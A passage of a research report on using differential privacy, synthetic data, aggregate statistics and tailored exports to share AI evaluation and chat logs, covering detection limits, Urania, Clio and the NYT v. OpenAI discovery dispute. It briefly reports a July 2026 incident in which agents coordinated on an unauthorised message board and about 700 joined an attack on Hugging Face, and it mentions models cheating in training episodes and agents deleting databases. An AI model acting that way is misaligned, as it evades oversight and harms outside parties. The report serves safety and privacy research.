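This is the limit on membership inference with the privacy budget multiplied by $k$, as group privacy requires. It holds no matter how the generator works or how good it is.

Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, give the exact ceiling for one unit, which has a second part. With $k\varepsilon$ in place of ε, it becomes

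$$\min\{e^{k\varepsilon}f,\;\;1-e^{-k\varepsilon}(1-f)\}.$$

The table shows this ceiling at ε = 1 for a test with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The last column shows what a developer could achieve by using the whole privacy budget on one noisy count of the incident and raising an alarm whenever the count exceeds 6.2.

| Units with the incident | Highest possible detection rate | Detection rate of the noisy count |
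|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 15% | 15% |
| 6 | 40% | 40% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 77% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99% |

At seven or more units, the ceiling imposes almost no limit. Below seven, the noisy count reaches the ceiling exactly, but only because the developer knew what to count and measured nothing else. A synthetic log for general use has to spread its privacy budget over many patterns, so it will usually do much worse.

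The ceiling is somewhat higher if the researcher compares the log with one in which the same runs ended harmlessly. This comparison replaces each run, so an add-or-remove guarantee allows a factor of $e^{2k\varepsilon}$. An incident in a single run could then be detected at most 0.74% of the time, and an incident spanning three runs at most 40% of the time.

The guarantee also limits what a researcher can conclude from any result. Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 1% chance that the log contains one extra run with an incident. At ε = 1, no release can justify raising that estimate above 2.7% or lowering it below 0.37%. A release with no sign of an incident is therefore very weak evidence that none occurred.

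This conflicts with how safety researchers search real logs. For a rare event such as an agent deleting a database, Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to focus on missing as few cases as possible, because a person can easily check the flagged ones by hand. In a private release at ε = 1, a test with a 50% chance of catching an incident in one unit would also raise false alarms on at least 18% of logs without it. A person also couldn't check the flagged records by hand, because a synthetic run doesn't record a real event.

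*Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* (2015) calls outlier detection and privacy protection "intrinsically conflicting tasks", and instead releases statistics about outliers, such as how many lie in a given region of the data. According to *DPOAD* (2022), accurate answers about whether particular records exist require relaxing the guarantee. One earlier method assumes that the data owner already knows which records are outliers and removes them first.

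Relaxing the guarantee is hard to defend for unusual hospital patients, because they are the easiest to identify, but easier to defend for an unusual agent run that contains nobody's personal data.

A privately trained model fits unusual records poorly, and *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy* (2019) uses this to detect them. A developer could look for unusual runs in its real log this way, but outsiders with only the synthetic log could not, because those runs would probably be missing from it.

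### When ε is large

At ε = 10, the ceiling no longer limits detection in practice, even for an incident in one unit, but a generator may still fail to preserve the incident.

*ContinuousBench* (2026) tested whether models could learn facts from private synthetic text. On one collection of documents, models trained on non-private synthetic text answered 92.5% of questions correctly, but those trained on text from a private generator at ε = 10 answered only 3.86% correctly. A standard measure of similarity to the real text, on which 1 is best, fell only from 0.83 to 0.73. *ContinuousBench* attributes the loss of facts to rare words such as names and numbers. The model gives these words low probability, so they produce large gradients, which DP-SGD shrinks the most. A synthetic incident report could therefore have the right style and topic but the wrong details.

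Some generators are designed to leave out rare texts. The one in *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026) keeps its output away from any text with too few similar neighbours, which ruled out 90% of the texts in one of four test collections. Recall, or how much of the real collection the synthetic texts cover, was 0.03 at ε = 4 and only 0.04 with no limit on ε, so loosening the privacy budget would not bring those texts back.

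A large published ε can also make a guarantee look weaker than it is. The US Census Bureau reported ε = 19.61 for its 2020 redistricting data, which by itself allows an almost perfect test for a change in one person's record. But the bureau calculated that figure from a stricter guarantee. Terada and colleagues show that the stricter guarantee is equivalent to ε = 4.25 for a test with 1% false alarms, which limits the detection rate to 70%. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* puts that limit at 49% for the type of noise the bureau used. Researchers who want to know whether an incident could show up in a release should therefore ask for the full detection curve.

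### The choice of unit decides what is rare

The same incident can be common or rare depending on what the guarantee protects. Suppose ten organisations supplied the 500 tasks in an evaluation with 20,000 runs. Agents delete a database in 12 runs, all on three tasks from one organisation. At ε = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the ceilings are as follows.

| Privacy unit | Units with the incident | Highest possible detection rate |
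|---|---|---|
| One run | 12 | Practically no limit |
| One task, with all its runs | 3 | 2.0% |
| One organisation, with all its tasks | 1 | 0.27% |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

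If the privacy unit is one agent's run, a behaviour found in 700 runs is easy to detect, because the noise on a count at ε = 1 is tiny by comparison. If the unit is the whole set of experiments, the incident occurs in only one unit, and the chance of detecting it is at most 0.27%. Treating each experiment as a unit would help little, because OpenAI launched only several large ones. Few developers would have enough experiments to fit a generator that way.

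Even if the unit is one run, the release could hide how the incident began and still show that many agents took part. According to METR, a single agent set up the main message board, so its run is only one unit. A second agent coordinated much of the work, and in nine of 30 runs that METR sampled at random, the agent had received assignments that traced back to this coordinator. The coordinator's instructions might still appear in a release because they are in other agents' runs, but its private reasoning is only in its own run.

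A run-level guarantee also covers less than it seems to, because it hides a run's own record but not its influence on other runs. The guarantee is defined by comparing the real log with the same log minus one run, leaving every other run unchanged. But if the agent that started the message board had never run, hundreds of other runs might have gone differently.

### Secrets that many runs share

Differential privacy does not hide facts about the whole population of runs, and a secret that recurs across many runs is such a fact. Suppose agents attempt each task in a benchmark 100 times, and the correct answer appears in 60 of those runs. At ε = 1 per run, the guarantee for the answer is only ε = 60, which offers no meaningful protection.

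The developer could reduce this to 1 by setting ε to 1/60 for each run. The noise on a count of successful runs would then have a scale of 60, as large as the count itself, so the release would hide each task's success rate as well as the answer. Protecting each task as a whole has the same drawback, because outsiders could no longer tell which tasks are faulty. No useful run-level guarantee can hide secrets that appear in every run, such as the developer's hidden instructions to the agent.

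*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in ordinary text. In one example, an employee of the energy company Enron emailed his wife's social security number to a colleague, so removing everything the wife wrote would not remove her number. In another, Alice tells Bob about her divorce and Bob tells Charlie. Deleting Alice's messages, or even her whole conversation with Bob, leaves the secret in Bob's messages to Charlie.

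Repeating a secret does not make it less private. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak about shell companies, for over a year before publishing anything. If a release protected each journalist at ε = 1, the secret they shared would be protected only at ε = 300. Lowering that to 1 would require adding noise with a scale of 300 to any count of people.

Brown and colleagues would ideally protect each secret as a unit, but they point out that someone would then have to decide where each secret begins and ends. Differential privacy is attractive partly because it avoids that decision. They accept that its formal guarantee still holds and that real leakage is often lower than the guarantee allows. But they object that the guarantee can fall far short of what people expect when told their privacy is protected. The objection applies to evaluation logs too, because an algorithm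 that protects individual runs cannot distinguish a secret that appears in 300 runs from a research finding about 300 runs.

Some business secrets are statistics. *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing* (2023) gives the example of a cloud provider that wants to share records of how its computers perform without revealing its mix of server types. *Attribute Privacy* (2020) mentions a company whose customer demographics could reveal its marketing strategy. Both papers propose other guarantees for such cases, because differential privacy is meant to allow the release of accurate statistics.

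AI developers have similar secrets. OpenAI removed some figures from METR's public report to protect its intellectual property, including details about the size of some agents' budgets. It also withheld some information about how it trained and used one of the models, and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 excerpts. A differentially private release could have revealed the average budget almost exactly, because thousands of runs contributed to it.

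*Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) offers a guarantee for the content of a secret. A model satisfies it if an observer can't tell whether the training text contained the secret or a blank in its place. The guarantee can also cover a group of related secrets. One simple way to satisfy it is to blank out every secret before training, but the developer has to find them all.

Sensitive text is easier to remove from an evaluation log than from private conversations, because the developer already has the answer key and the hidden instructions and can search for both. A hazardous technique is harder to remove, because agents may discover one that nobody has listed and describe it differently in each run. Blanking out the answers would also prevent outside researchers from checking whether the answers were right.

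### Whose privacy is at stake in an evaluation?

If an agent works on an invented puzzle in a closed test environment, its run may contain nothing about any person. A run-level guarantee would then hide rare incidents without protecting anyone's privacy. Kirgis and colleagues expect benchmark creators and developers to resist releasing logs because of contamination (test answers leaking into future training data), trade secrets and privacy. A run-level guarantee does little about contamination or trade secrets, and runs like this one may raise no privacy concern.

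The developer still has to check the logs for personal data. Besides traces of task writers and graders, a log may contain outsiders' data that nobody expected. In the July incident, the agents were working on benchmark tasks with no real users, but some reached another company's private systems.

The answer changes if the test tasks come from real people's data. Suppose a developer turns support requests from 5,000 users into 5,000 tasks and tests 40 models on each. The log then has 200,000 runs, and each user's request appears in 40 of them. A guarantee of ε = 1 per run gives each user the much weaker guarantee of ε = 40. To give each user ε = 1, the developer has to treat all the runs that came from one person as a single unit.

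That leaves 5,000 units, fewer than the tens of thousands that private fine-tuning for text typically needs. Testing more models would add runs without adding people. If the tasks came from companies' code, the natural unit would be a company, and there would probably be even fewer units.

One run can also involve several people, such as the user whose request became the task, the contractor who edited it and another who graded the result. Ponomareva and colleagues discuss a similar problem with email. One solution is to attribute each message to everyone who sent or received it, and then keep only a few messages per person, such as two.

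In an evaluation log, this rule could remove almost everything. If a contractor graded 3,000 runs, it would keep only two of them and drop the rest entirely. It may be better to remove all traces of the graders and reserve the formal guarantee for the users. Ponomareva and colleagues also mention methods that give two guarantees at once, a stronger one for each record and a weaker one for everything a person contributed.

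### Ratings, practice episodes and loss curves

**Preference ratings** come from people, whom differential privacy can protect. Suppose 500 raters each compare 200 pairs of answers. A guarantee of ε = 1 per rating gives only ε = 200 for all of a rater's ratings together. If the developer instead protects each rater's full set of ratings at ε = 1, the noise added to a count of ratings has a scale of 200, so the count is off by up to 600 in 95% of cases.

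Out of 100,000 ratings, that is 0.6 percentage points, which is accurate enough to show how often raters prefer the longer answer. But 500 raters are far too few for private fine-tuning of a text generator. The release would also hide a single rater who always rewards flattery, even though that rater could have affected the model. Privacy and safety research do conflict here, because the unusual unit is a person. If the prompts came from users, the developer would need to protect them separately.

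**Practice episodes** often involve no people, and then the same reasoning applies as for evaluations with invented tasks. But later episodes depend on earlier ones. A model might discover a way to cheat in one episode, be rewarded for it, and repeat it in thousands more. A release that protects single episodes could show that cheating became common but hide the episode where it began.

This dependence also makes it harder to protect people whose data went into the episodes. Ponomareva and colleagues explain that a developer must be able to divide the data into units, or at least work out how a change to one unit could affect the output. If the model memorised a phrase from a real user's conversation in an early episode, the phrase could reappear in any later episode, including those based on other people's data. Grouping the user's own episodes into one unit would not cover those later episodes.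 The developer would need to limit the user's influence during training, for example with DP-SGD.

**Loss curves** don't fit the framework well, because each curve is a single sequence with no population of units behind it. There are three possible units, and none works well:

- **One step of training.** The guarantee would hide the exact loss at that step, but the neighbouring steps would reveal it almost as well.
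- **One whole training run.** A developer with 12 large runs would have 12 units. Hiding any one of them would take so much noise that little of the curves' shape would remain.
- **One person's training data.** This unit makes sense for privacy, but a person's data affects the model and therefore every later point on the curve. A guarantee would again require private training.

A synthetic loss curve would be of little use. Researchers may want to know why the loss suddenly rose at a particular step, and the generator could smooth out that rise. The main reason to withhold a loss curve is usually commercial, and adding noise to protect individuals does not address that.

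## What can private aggregate statistics show about AI use?

Private aggregate statistics can show what people commonly use an AI system for and how often a specified behaviour occurs, even if that behaviour depends on the order of events. The developer analyses the real logs and publishes only noisy results, without having to generate artificial conversations. The main drawback is that someone must choose the questions beforehand.

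### How Urania summarises conversations

Urania, a system from Google, produces a list of the topics that people discuss with a chatbot. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, describe four steps:

1. **Summarise.** A language model condenses each conversation into one sentence, and the software turns the sentence into an embedding.
2. **Group.** A differentially private clustering algorithm chooses a set of central points, each representing a common kind of conversation. The software assigns every conversation to the nearest point but does not publish the assignments.
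3. **Choose keywords.** The software adds noise to the size of each group and drops groups that seem too small. For a sample of conversations in each remaining group, a language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The software adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent keywords.
4. **Describe.** A language model writes a title and a short description of each group from the keywords alone.

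The last step uses no privacy budget because its model never processes the conversations. The models in the first and third steps process them one at a time. If a user tricks one of these models into writing something strange, that conversation's effect on the release is limited in the same way as any other's.

The privacy guarantee applies to each conversation separately, so people who use the chatbot often get weaker protection. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) describes ε as limiting the influence of "any single user", but the proof only covers a single conversation. Liu and colleagues leave protection for all of a user's conversations together to future work.

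### What Urania kept and lost

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and compared it with a similar pipeline that had no privacy guarantee. In this table, the total ε covers the clustering, group sizes, keyword counts and construction of the keyword list. Topic coverage is the share of the non-private pipeline's topics that Urania also found.

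| Total ε | Topic coverage | Similarity to the nearest non-private description | How often an AI judge preferred Urania |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 72% | 0.75 | 62% |
| 14 | 46% | 0.75 | 65% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.75 | 69% |
| 5 | 8% | 0.77 | 64% |
| No noise | 91% | 0.76 | not reported |

Urania missed only 9% of the topics without noise, so most of the loss at stricter privacy settings came from noise. Liu and colleagues mainly blame the clustering step, which found fewer useful cluster centers as the privacy budget (ε) shrank. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at ε = 17 to about 300 at ε = 5.

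The other two measures barely changed, but they are poor measures of what was lost. The similarity score compares each of Urania's descriptions with the closest non-private one, so a few hundred broad descriptions can score well and still miss most topics. The AI judge's preference is also weak evidence, because a language model that scored the descriptions separately gave both pipelines average scores below 1.4 out of 5. When one user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the non-private pipeline filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

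Liu and colleagues also tried to detect whether a sensitive health conversation was among 100 invented ones. Their attack had an AUC of 0.53 against Urania at ε = 21 and 0.58 against the non-private pipeline. Knop and Liu call this evidence of significantly stronger protection. But each AUC came from 200 runs, and chance alone would produce differences of about 0.06 between two such figures. The case for Urania's privacy therefore depends on the proof.

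### Clio: protection without a formal guarantee

Anthropic's *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) also summarises conversations, groups them and describes the groups, but it adds no noise. The model that describes each group reads a sample of the group's conversation summaries, so the descriptions can be much more specific than those based on a list of keywords. Clio relies on four protections. It instructs the model to leave private details out of both the conversation summaries and the group descriptions. It discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. Another model then reads the descriptions and removes any group that still contains private information.

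To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known subjects. Clio assigned 94% to the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, it assigned 84% correctly. In both tests, Clio received the list of subjects and only had to sort its groups into them. When it had to create its own categories, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics in a category that included troubleshooting technology.

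The privacy audit used 5,000 real conversations. A language model found private information in about 10% of the original conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions. The model had been 98% accurate on a test set with known answers. The audit's standard was looser than differential privacy, because it allowed details that narrowed a person down to one of a few thousand.

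The audit also checked far fewer descriptions than conversations. If each group held about 100 conversations, as Tamkin and colleagues assume when estimating costs, it checked about 50 descriptions. Finding no private information in 50 descriptions is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

Liu and colleagues object that Clio's protection depends on how well particular models follow instructions, so it may change whenever the developer replaces a model. Minimum group sizes also have a weakness, which Götz, Machanavajjhala and colleagues (2009) describe in *Publishing Search Logs*. An attacker can open several accounts and submit the same fake queries from each, so a group that appears to contain many people might contain one real person and the attacker's accounts. Nobody has shown that this works against Clio, but a minimum number of accounts can't guarantee that it won't.

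Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio has no formal privacy guarantee, and say that its detailed written descriptions make one difficult to provide. They argue that Clio can find patterns nobody thought to look for. It identified thousands of specific uses, and found that elder care came up unusually often in Japanese-language conversations. It also exposed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken the rules.

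That last discovery is weaker evidence for private statistics than it seems. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. With these protections on, Clio might have missed the network. Tamkin and colleagues also say that Clio is not useful for finding an isolated example of extreme misuse.

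Urania's formal guarantee gives it only a limited advantage over Clio. At ε = 17, the private setting that kept the most topics, the guarantee allows a single conversation to make an outcome up to 24 million times as likely. It still limits the damage from a badly behaved model, which Clio's protections do not. But Clio's size limits apply to the number of accounts as well as conversations, while Urania doesn't account for how many conversations came from the same person.

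### What researchers could do with private search logs

Search companies faced a similar problem long before chatbot companies did. In 2006 AOL published three months of searches by 650,000 people, replacing their names with numbers. Reporters soon identified a 62-year-old widow in Georgia from her searches.

In *Releasing Search Queries and Clicks Privately* (2009), Korolova, Kenthapadi and colleagues proposed publishing only common searches. Their algorithm keeps a limited number of searches from each user, adds noise to the count of each search, and publishes those whose noisy count passes a threshold. It also publishes a new noisy count for each of these searches and noisy counts of clicks on the results. With a limit of 20 searches per user, a search that occurs more than 170 times will almost certainly appear, and one that occurs fewer than 110 times almost certainly won't.

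With ε = 2.3 for choosing the searches, the algorithm released less than 1% of the distinct searches in a week of real data, but these made up 10% to 35% of all searches, depending on the limit per user. That was enough for some research. Korolova and colleagues found that the nine most common fears in searches containing "fear of" were the same in the private release and the original log, in a slightly different order. Four of the nine were social fears, such as commitment and public speaking, compared with only one of the top nine in a telephone survey.

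The release worked less well for suggesting advertising keywords. It yielded 14% to 25% as many suggestions as the original log when starting from a shoe retailer's website, and only 4% to 7% for websites about depression and suicide. These results are somewhat optimistic, because the experiment did not apply the limit on each user's clicks that the guarantee requires.

Neither of those uses depends on the order of searches. Korolova and colleagues could not directly release examples of users rephrasing a search. They suggested generating artificial search sessions from the published counts, but did not know whether the sessions would make sense.

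Götz and colleagues tried to publish pairs of consecutive searches. They used a month of searches by 500,000 people, which contained about three million distinct pairs. Their algorithm published 331 of these when it counted one pair per user, but only 13 when it counted up to 40 per user, because the higher limit required more noise and a higher threshold.

They also proved that δ must be above zero for this task. With searches of up to three words from a large vocabulary, there are about $5\times10^{35}$ possible pairs. If an algorithm with ε = 1 and δ = 0 publishes each common pair even 1% of the time, it must also publish a huge number of pairs that hardly anyone typed. As a result, it makes more mistakes than an algorithm that publishes nothing.

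The 331 pairs were a poor basis for learning how people rephrase searches. Suggestions based on them were about as accurate as those from a log with weaker protection, but covered few searches. Götz and colleagues explain that a general pattern, such as replacing one phrase with another, can be common even if every exact pair of searches that contains it is rare. The threshold removed the rare pairs, and the pattern with them. Counting the phrase patterns in the real log first would have avoided much of this loss, but only if someone had known that researchers wanted them.

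### Facebook's table of shared links

In 2018 Facebook agreed to let academics study its effects on elections and democracy. It wanted to give them a system that would answer their questions with noise added. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (Kifer, Messing and colleagues, 2020) reports that existing systems could not handle the amount of data and were designed for only one row per user. Facebook published a fixed table of noisy counts instead.

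*Facebook Privacy-Protected Full URLs Data Set* (Messing, DeGregorio and colleagues, 2020) describes a table of links that users shared publicly more than about 100 times. The table breaks down views and other interactions by month, country, age and gender, and by political leaning in the United States. Researchers can therefore compare how widely different age groups saw a false story. They can't follow one person from a false story to a later correction, because the table counts actions on each link separately.

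The formal guarantee covers a single action, such as viewing or sharing a link. Facebook added enough noise to give 99% of users strong protection for all their actions together, but the most active 1% get weaker protection. Kifer and colleagues call this a compromise that is better than withholding the data, but say Facebook should keep working towards a full guarantee for every user.

### Correcting for known noise

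Noisy counts can mislead researchers who treat them as exact. In its *URL Shares FAQ*, Facebook tells users of its table that in most situations "ignoring the noise and pretending it won't matter is a mistake." But the developer knows how the noise was generated and can publish its size without weakening the privacy guarantee, so that researchers can correct for it.

Suppose a developer publishes the number of refusals for each of 1,000 topics, and a researcher wants to know how strongly refusals predict complaints. Let $x$ be the true number of refusals and σ² the variance of the noise. If β is the true slope of the line relating complaints to refusals, an ordinary regression on the noisy numbers gives, on average in large samples, about

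$$\beta\times\frac{\operatorname{Var}(x)}{\operatorname{Var}(x)+\sigma^2}.$$

If the true numbers have a variance of 300 and the noise has a variance of 100, the estimated slope is 25% too small. A researcher can see that the published numbers have a variance of about 400 and knows that 100 of it is noise. Multiplying the estimate by 400/300 removes the bias.

With several variables, the errors can be worse. If refusals and conversation length are related, the estimated effect of length may include part of the effect of refusals. An estimate can be too large or have the wrong sign. *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* (Evans and King, 2022) adapted methods for ordinary measurement error to correct regressions on Facebook's table, which has more than 40 trillion values. The corrected results have larger standard errors because the correction removes the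 bias but can't restore the lost information.

The correction works best if the developer doesn't alter the noisy numbers. Facebook kept negative counts in its table for this reason. Suppose 1,000 rare topics have no conversations, and the developer adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each count. The positive and negative errors largely cancel, so the total will usually be within about 600 of zero. If the developer changes every negative count to zero, the total rises to about 4,000, although the true total is zero.

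A synthetic log can't avoid this problem so easily, because it can't contain a negative number of conversations. Its other errors are even harder to correct, because the connections that a generator drops or invents don't follow a known distribution. A developer who uses a marginal-based generator can at least publish its noisy tables alongside the synthetic records, with no additional privacy loss.

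Some errors in aggregate statistics are also hard to correct. In *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, Social Science One compares removing data to selection bias. Even if researchers know how much noise was added, they cannot tell from that which rare searches or links fell below a threshold.

### Questions about order that a count can answer

A developer can use simple counts to answer a question about the order of events in a conversation by classifying each real conversation before counting. Suppose researchers want to know how often users rephrase a request after the chatbot refuses it. The developer has 100,000 users and picks one conversation at random from each. A classifier then sorts the conversations into three groups: no refusal, a refusal followed by a rephrased request, and a refusal followed by anything else.

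Each user adds one to exactly one group, so the developer can publish all three counts with a single budget of ε = 1. If 8,000 conversations contain a refusal and 2,400 of those users rephrase their request, the true share is 30%, and the noise will usually change it by less than 0.05 percentage points. Picking one conversation per user affects what the result means, because heavy users count no more than occasional ones.

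The classifier's mistakes matter much more than the noise. If the classifier misses 10% of the rephrased requests and wrongly flags 10% of the other replies, the 30% share will appear as 34%. Researchers can correct this too if the developer measures the error rates on a sample checked by hand and publishes them, adding noise if the sample is private.

Counting broken instructions causes the same privacy loss whether the agent received the instruction one step earlier or 200 steps earlier. The developer can also publish averages, such as the number of messages between a refusal and a rephrased request. If the developer caps that number at 20, one user can change the total by at most 20. With 2,400 users and ε = 1, the noise added to the total would usually change the average by less than 0.03 messages.

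Someone still has to choose the question in advance, because the developer has to apply the classifier to the real log. Suppose a researcher sees the 30% figure and wonders whether users rephrase more often when the chatbot gives no reason for refusing. The researcher can't tell from the three published counts. The developer would have to label which refusals included a reason, count again and use more of the privacy budget.

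Researchers also have to fix their definitions before the count. They might disagree, for example, about whether a request for a milder version of the same thing is a rephrasing or a new request. They can try out definitions on public conversations before asking the developer to use any of the privacy budget. But these may not contain the behaviour that matters in a new system, so researchers may need to read its real logs under supervision to learn what to count.

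## What can be shared through tailored exports or controlled access?

A developer can share real logs without publishing them in full. It can tailor an export to one task, keeping the comparisons the task needs and removing identities, or it can let a few people study the logs under supervision or contract. Both can keep real events in their real order and show a single rare incident, which a strong differential privacy guarantee has to hide. But neither puts a mathematical limit on what can leak.

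### Repairing an agent without knowing the customer

Suppose a company asks an agent for customer A's records and the agent returns customer B's. To fix the fault, an outside engineer needs to know that the records belong to the wrong customer, but not who either customer is. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, tested whether an exported log could reveal the mismatch while hiding the names.

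The researchers built three data-processing workflows with invented customers and planted faults in them, such as wrong settings, incomplete reads, altered amounts and records from the wrong customer. The main test covered 240 executions, of which 210 had a fault. They exported the log of each execution in 15 ways. A diagnostic program read each export and could choose a repair from a public list of permitted changes. Trusted software then applied the repair to a copy of the original workspace, reran the workflow and checked the output.

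A separate attack program searched each export for the customer named in the request. It had a catalogue of 32 candidates and could decode e-mail addresses disguised in several ways. The table shows seven of the exports.

| Export | Correct output (of 210) | Customer singled out (of 240) | Full identifier found (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original log | 210 | 65 | 240 |
| Pattern-based redaction | 140 | 225 | 163 |
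| Identity fields removed | 140 | 221 | 226 |
| Presidio, a standard redaction tool | 184 | 202 | 235 |
| Metadata only | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Comparison facts | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| New pseudonyms for each execution | 210 | 0 | 0 |

Pattern-based redaction replaces anything that looks like an e-mail address or account key with a placeholder. After this redaction, the diagnostic program could not compare the request with the records, so it missed all 60 faults that involved another customer's data. It also missed 10 of the 30 faults with altered amounts, because it needed the customer's identity to select the right rows. Yet the redaction often left an encoded copy of the customer's address elsewhere, for example in a notification.

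The figure of 225 misleadingly makes redaction look worse than the original log. The original log exposed the customer every time, but it often exposed other customers too, and they tied for the attack's top score. Redaction removed many of these other customers from the tie. It also reduced the number of logs with a full identifier from 240 to 163, but fragments of an identifier were often enough to single out the customer.

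The last two exports preserve the comparison. For *comparison facts*, the exporter checks the real identities and reports whether all, some or none of the records belong to the requested customer. With pseudonyms, the exporter replaces every form of a customer's identifier with the same code, so that the recipient can make the comparison. In one example, the faulty workflow had returned 16 of customer B's records instead of 64 of customer A's. The diagnostic program could detect from either export that the filter was wrong and set it to "requested", and the trusted software then looked up which customer that was.

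This is good evidence for designing an export around a task. Standard redaction removes text based on how it looks, so it can delete a comparison that the engineer needs and miss an identifier in an unusual format. Someone who knows the task can work out the comparison before removing the names.

### What the tailored exports missed

The comparison facts suited the original diagnostic program partly because Xu and colleagues had designed both around the same families of faults. The researchers therefore tested the exports on an independently written program, using 42 new faulty executions. That program produced correct output for all 42 when given the original logs or the pseudonyms, and for 39 when given the comparison facts. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept at most two losses, so the comparison facts failed by one.

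In two of the three failures, the export had left out the column-separator setting that caused the fault. In the third, the program detected that the amounts didn't match and could not select between two repairs. The amounts differed only because they belonged to different customers. The pseudonymized export avoided this problem because it kept the transaction identifiers, which showed that the two sets of records were unrelated. A tailored export can therefore fail even on the same task if someone approaches it differently.

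Both exports also revealed information that the name search didn't detect. An attacker who already knew how many rows each customer had could single out the requested customer in 97 of the 240 executions. The result was the same for all 15 exports, including the metadata-only one, because every export kept the relevant count. Removing seven counters from the comparison facts stopped this attack, and the original program still repaired every fault. Xu and colleagues didn't test the independent program on this version.

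Pseudonyms could also help an attacker link executions. In one workflow, an attack to identify pairs of exports with the same customer and input data had an AUC of 0.96 for pseudonyms that changed with each execution and 0.66 for comparison facts. For pseudonyms that stayed the same across the batch, the AUC was 1 in all three workflows.

In a smaller test, a language model ran the workflow. Redaction again hid every ownership fault from the diagnostic program, while comparison facts revealed all 36. But when another language model had to name the type of fault, it was right in only 30 of 144 cases with comparison facts and 26 with metadata alone. An export that works for a program with fixed rules may not help a language model much.

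None of this is a formal guarantee. A score of zero means only that one set of matching rules found nothing, and Xu and colleagues wrote the pseudonym software for the same forms of identifier that the rules search for. They didn't test attacks that use a language model or other outside knowledge, the kind that identified scientists from interviews that didn't include their names.

A comparison fact also can't satisfy differential privacy with any useful budget, because it is exact. If one customer's records can change the answer from "none" to "all", an outcome that was impossible becomes certain, and differential privacy then holds only with δ = 1, which gives no protection. The same exactness lets an engineer see a fault that happened only once.

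### Twenty million conversations in court

The holder of a log and the people who need it may disagree about what to remove, as happened in a lawsuit over ChatGPT. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles, and other news organisations later joined. They wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs to find out how often it reproduced their work. They first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million and finally agreed to 20 million.

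In October 2025 OpenAI offered to search the sample of 20 million conversations and hand over only those related to the plaintiffs' works. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) cited the plaintiffs' estimate that these made up 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations, which would be 200 to 1,200 of the sample. Classifiers could supply statistics about the rest. OpenAI argued that removing names and contact details from a conversation about someone's finances or immigration status doesn't make it less private. It also pointed out that the court had refused to make the Times hand over its own chatbot logs.

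The news organisations wanted the whole sample and, in a letter to the court, called the privacy concern "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2025). Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

According to the National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the judges relied on three safeguards: the small size of the sample compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order that restricts how the parties may use evidence. They also found that conversations unrelated to the news articles could matter, because OpenAI's fair use defence depends on how people use ChatGPT in general. Stein held that Wang didn't have to choose the least burdensome method.

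According to the National Law Review, if one party runs the searches and returns only the results, the other can't check whether the results are complete or try a different hypothesis. OpenAI's proposal would have protected users better, but the plaintiffs would have had to trust OpenAI's searches. Researchers who can't run their own searches face the same problem.

Accounts of what happened next differ in part. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026) complained that the first version of the sample had over 19 billion redactions, or nearly a thousand per conversation. They quote Wang as telling OpenAI that its extra redactions had made the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version a week before the period for gathering evidence ended. The plaintiffs say it still masked some of their names and web addresses, which made it harder to search for their articles.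 If so, the redaction removed evidence the recipients needed, as redaction did in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

The plaintiffs also say that OpenAI replaced over a million of the conversations they had selected because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They argue that this made the sample less representative. They accuse OpenAI of telling the court that it couldn't search its logs when it already had tools to do so and had removed identifying details from 78 million conversations. The public copy of the motion blanks out many of the descriptions of these tools and tests, so outsiders can't judge the accusation.

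OpenAI rejects this account. It replied in August that the plaintiffs were trying to avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The company says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it complied with the order and set up tight controls to stop the Times copying or printing irrelevant conversations.

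In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which can decide a case without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

The case shows that a court may accept a protective order and imperfect redaction instead of a formal privacy guarantee, even for millions of people who had no say in the decision. It does not give researchers a right to the logs.

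### Sending the code to the data

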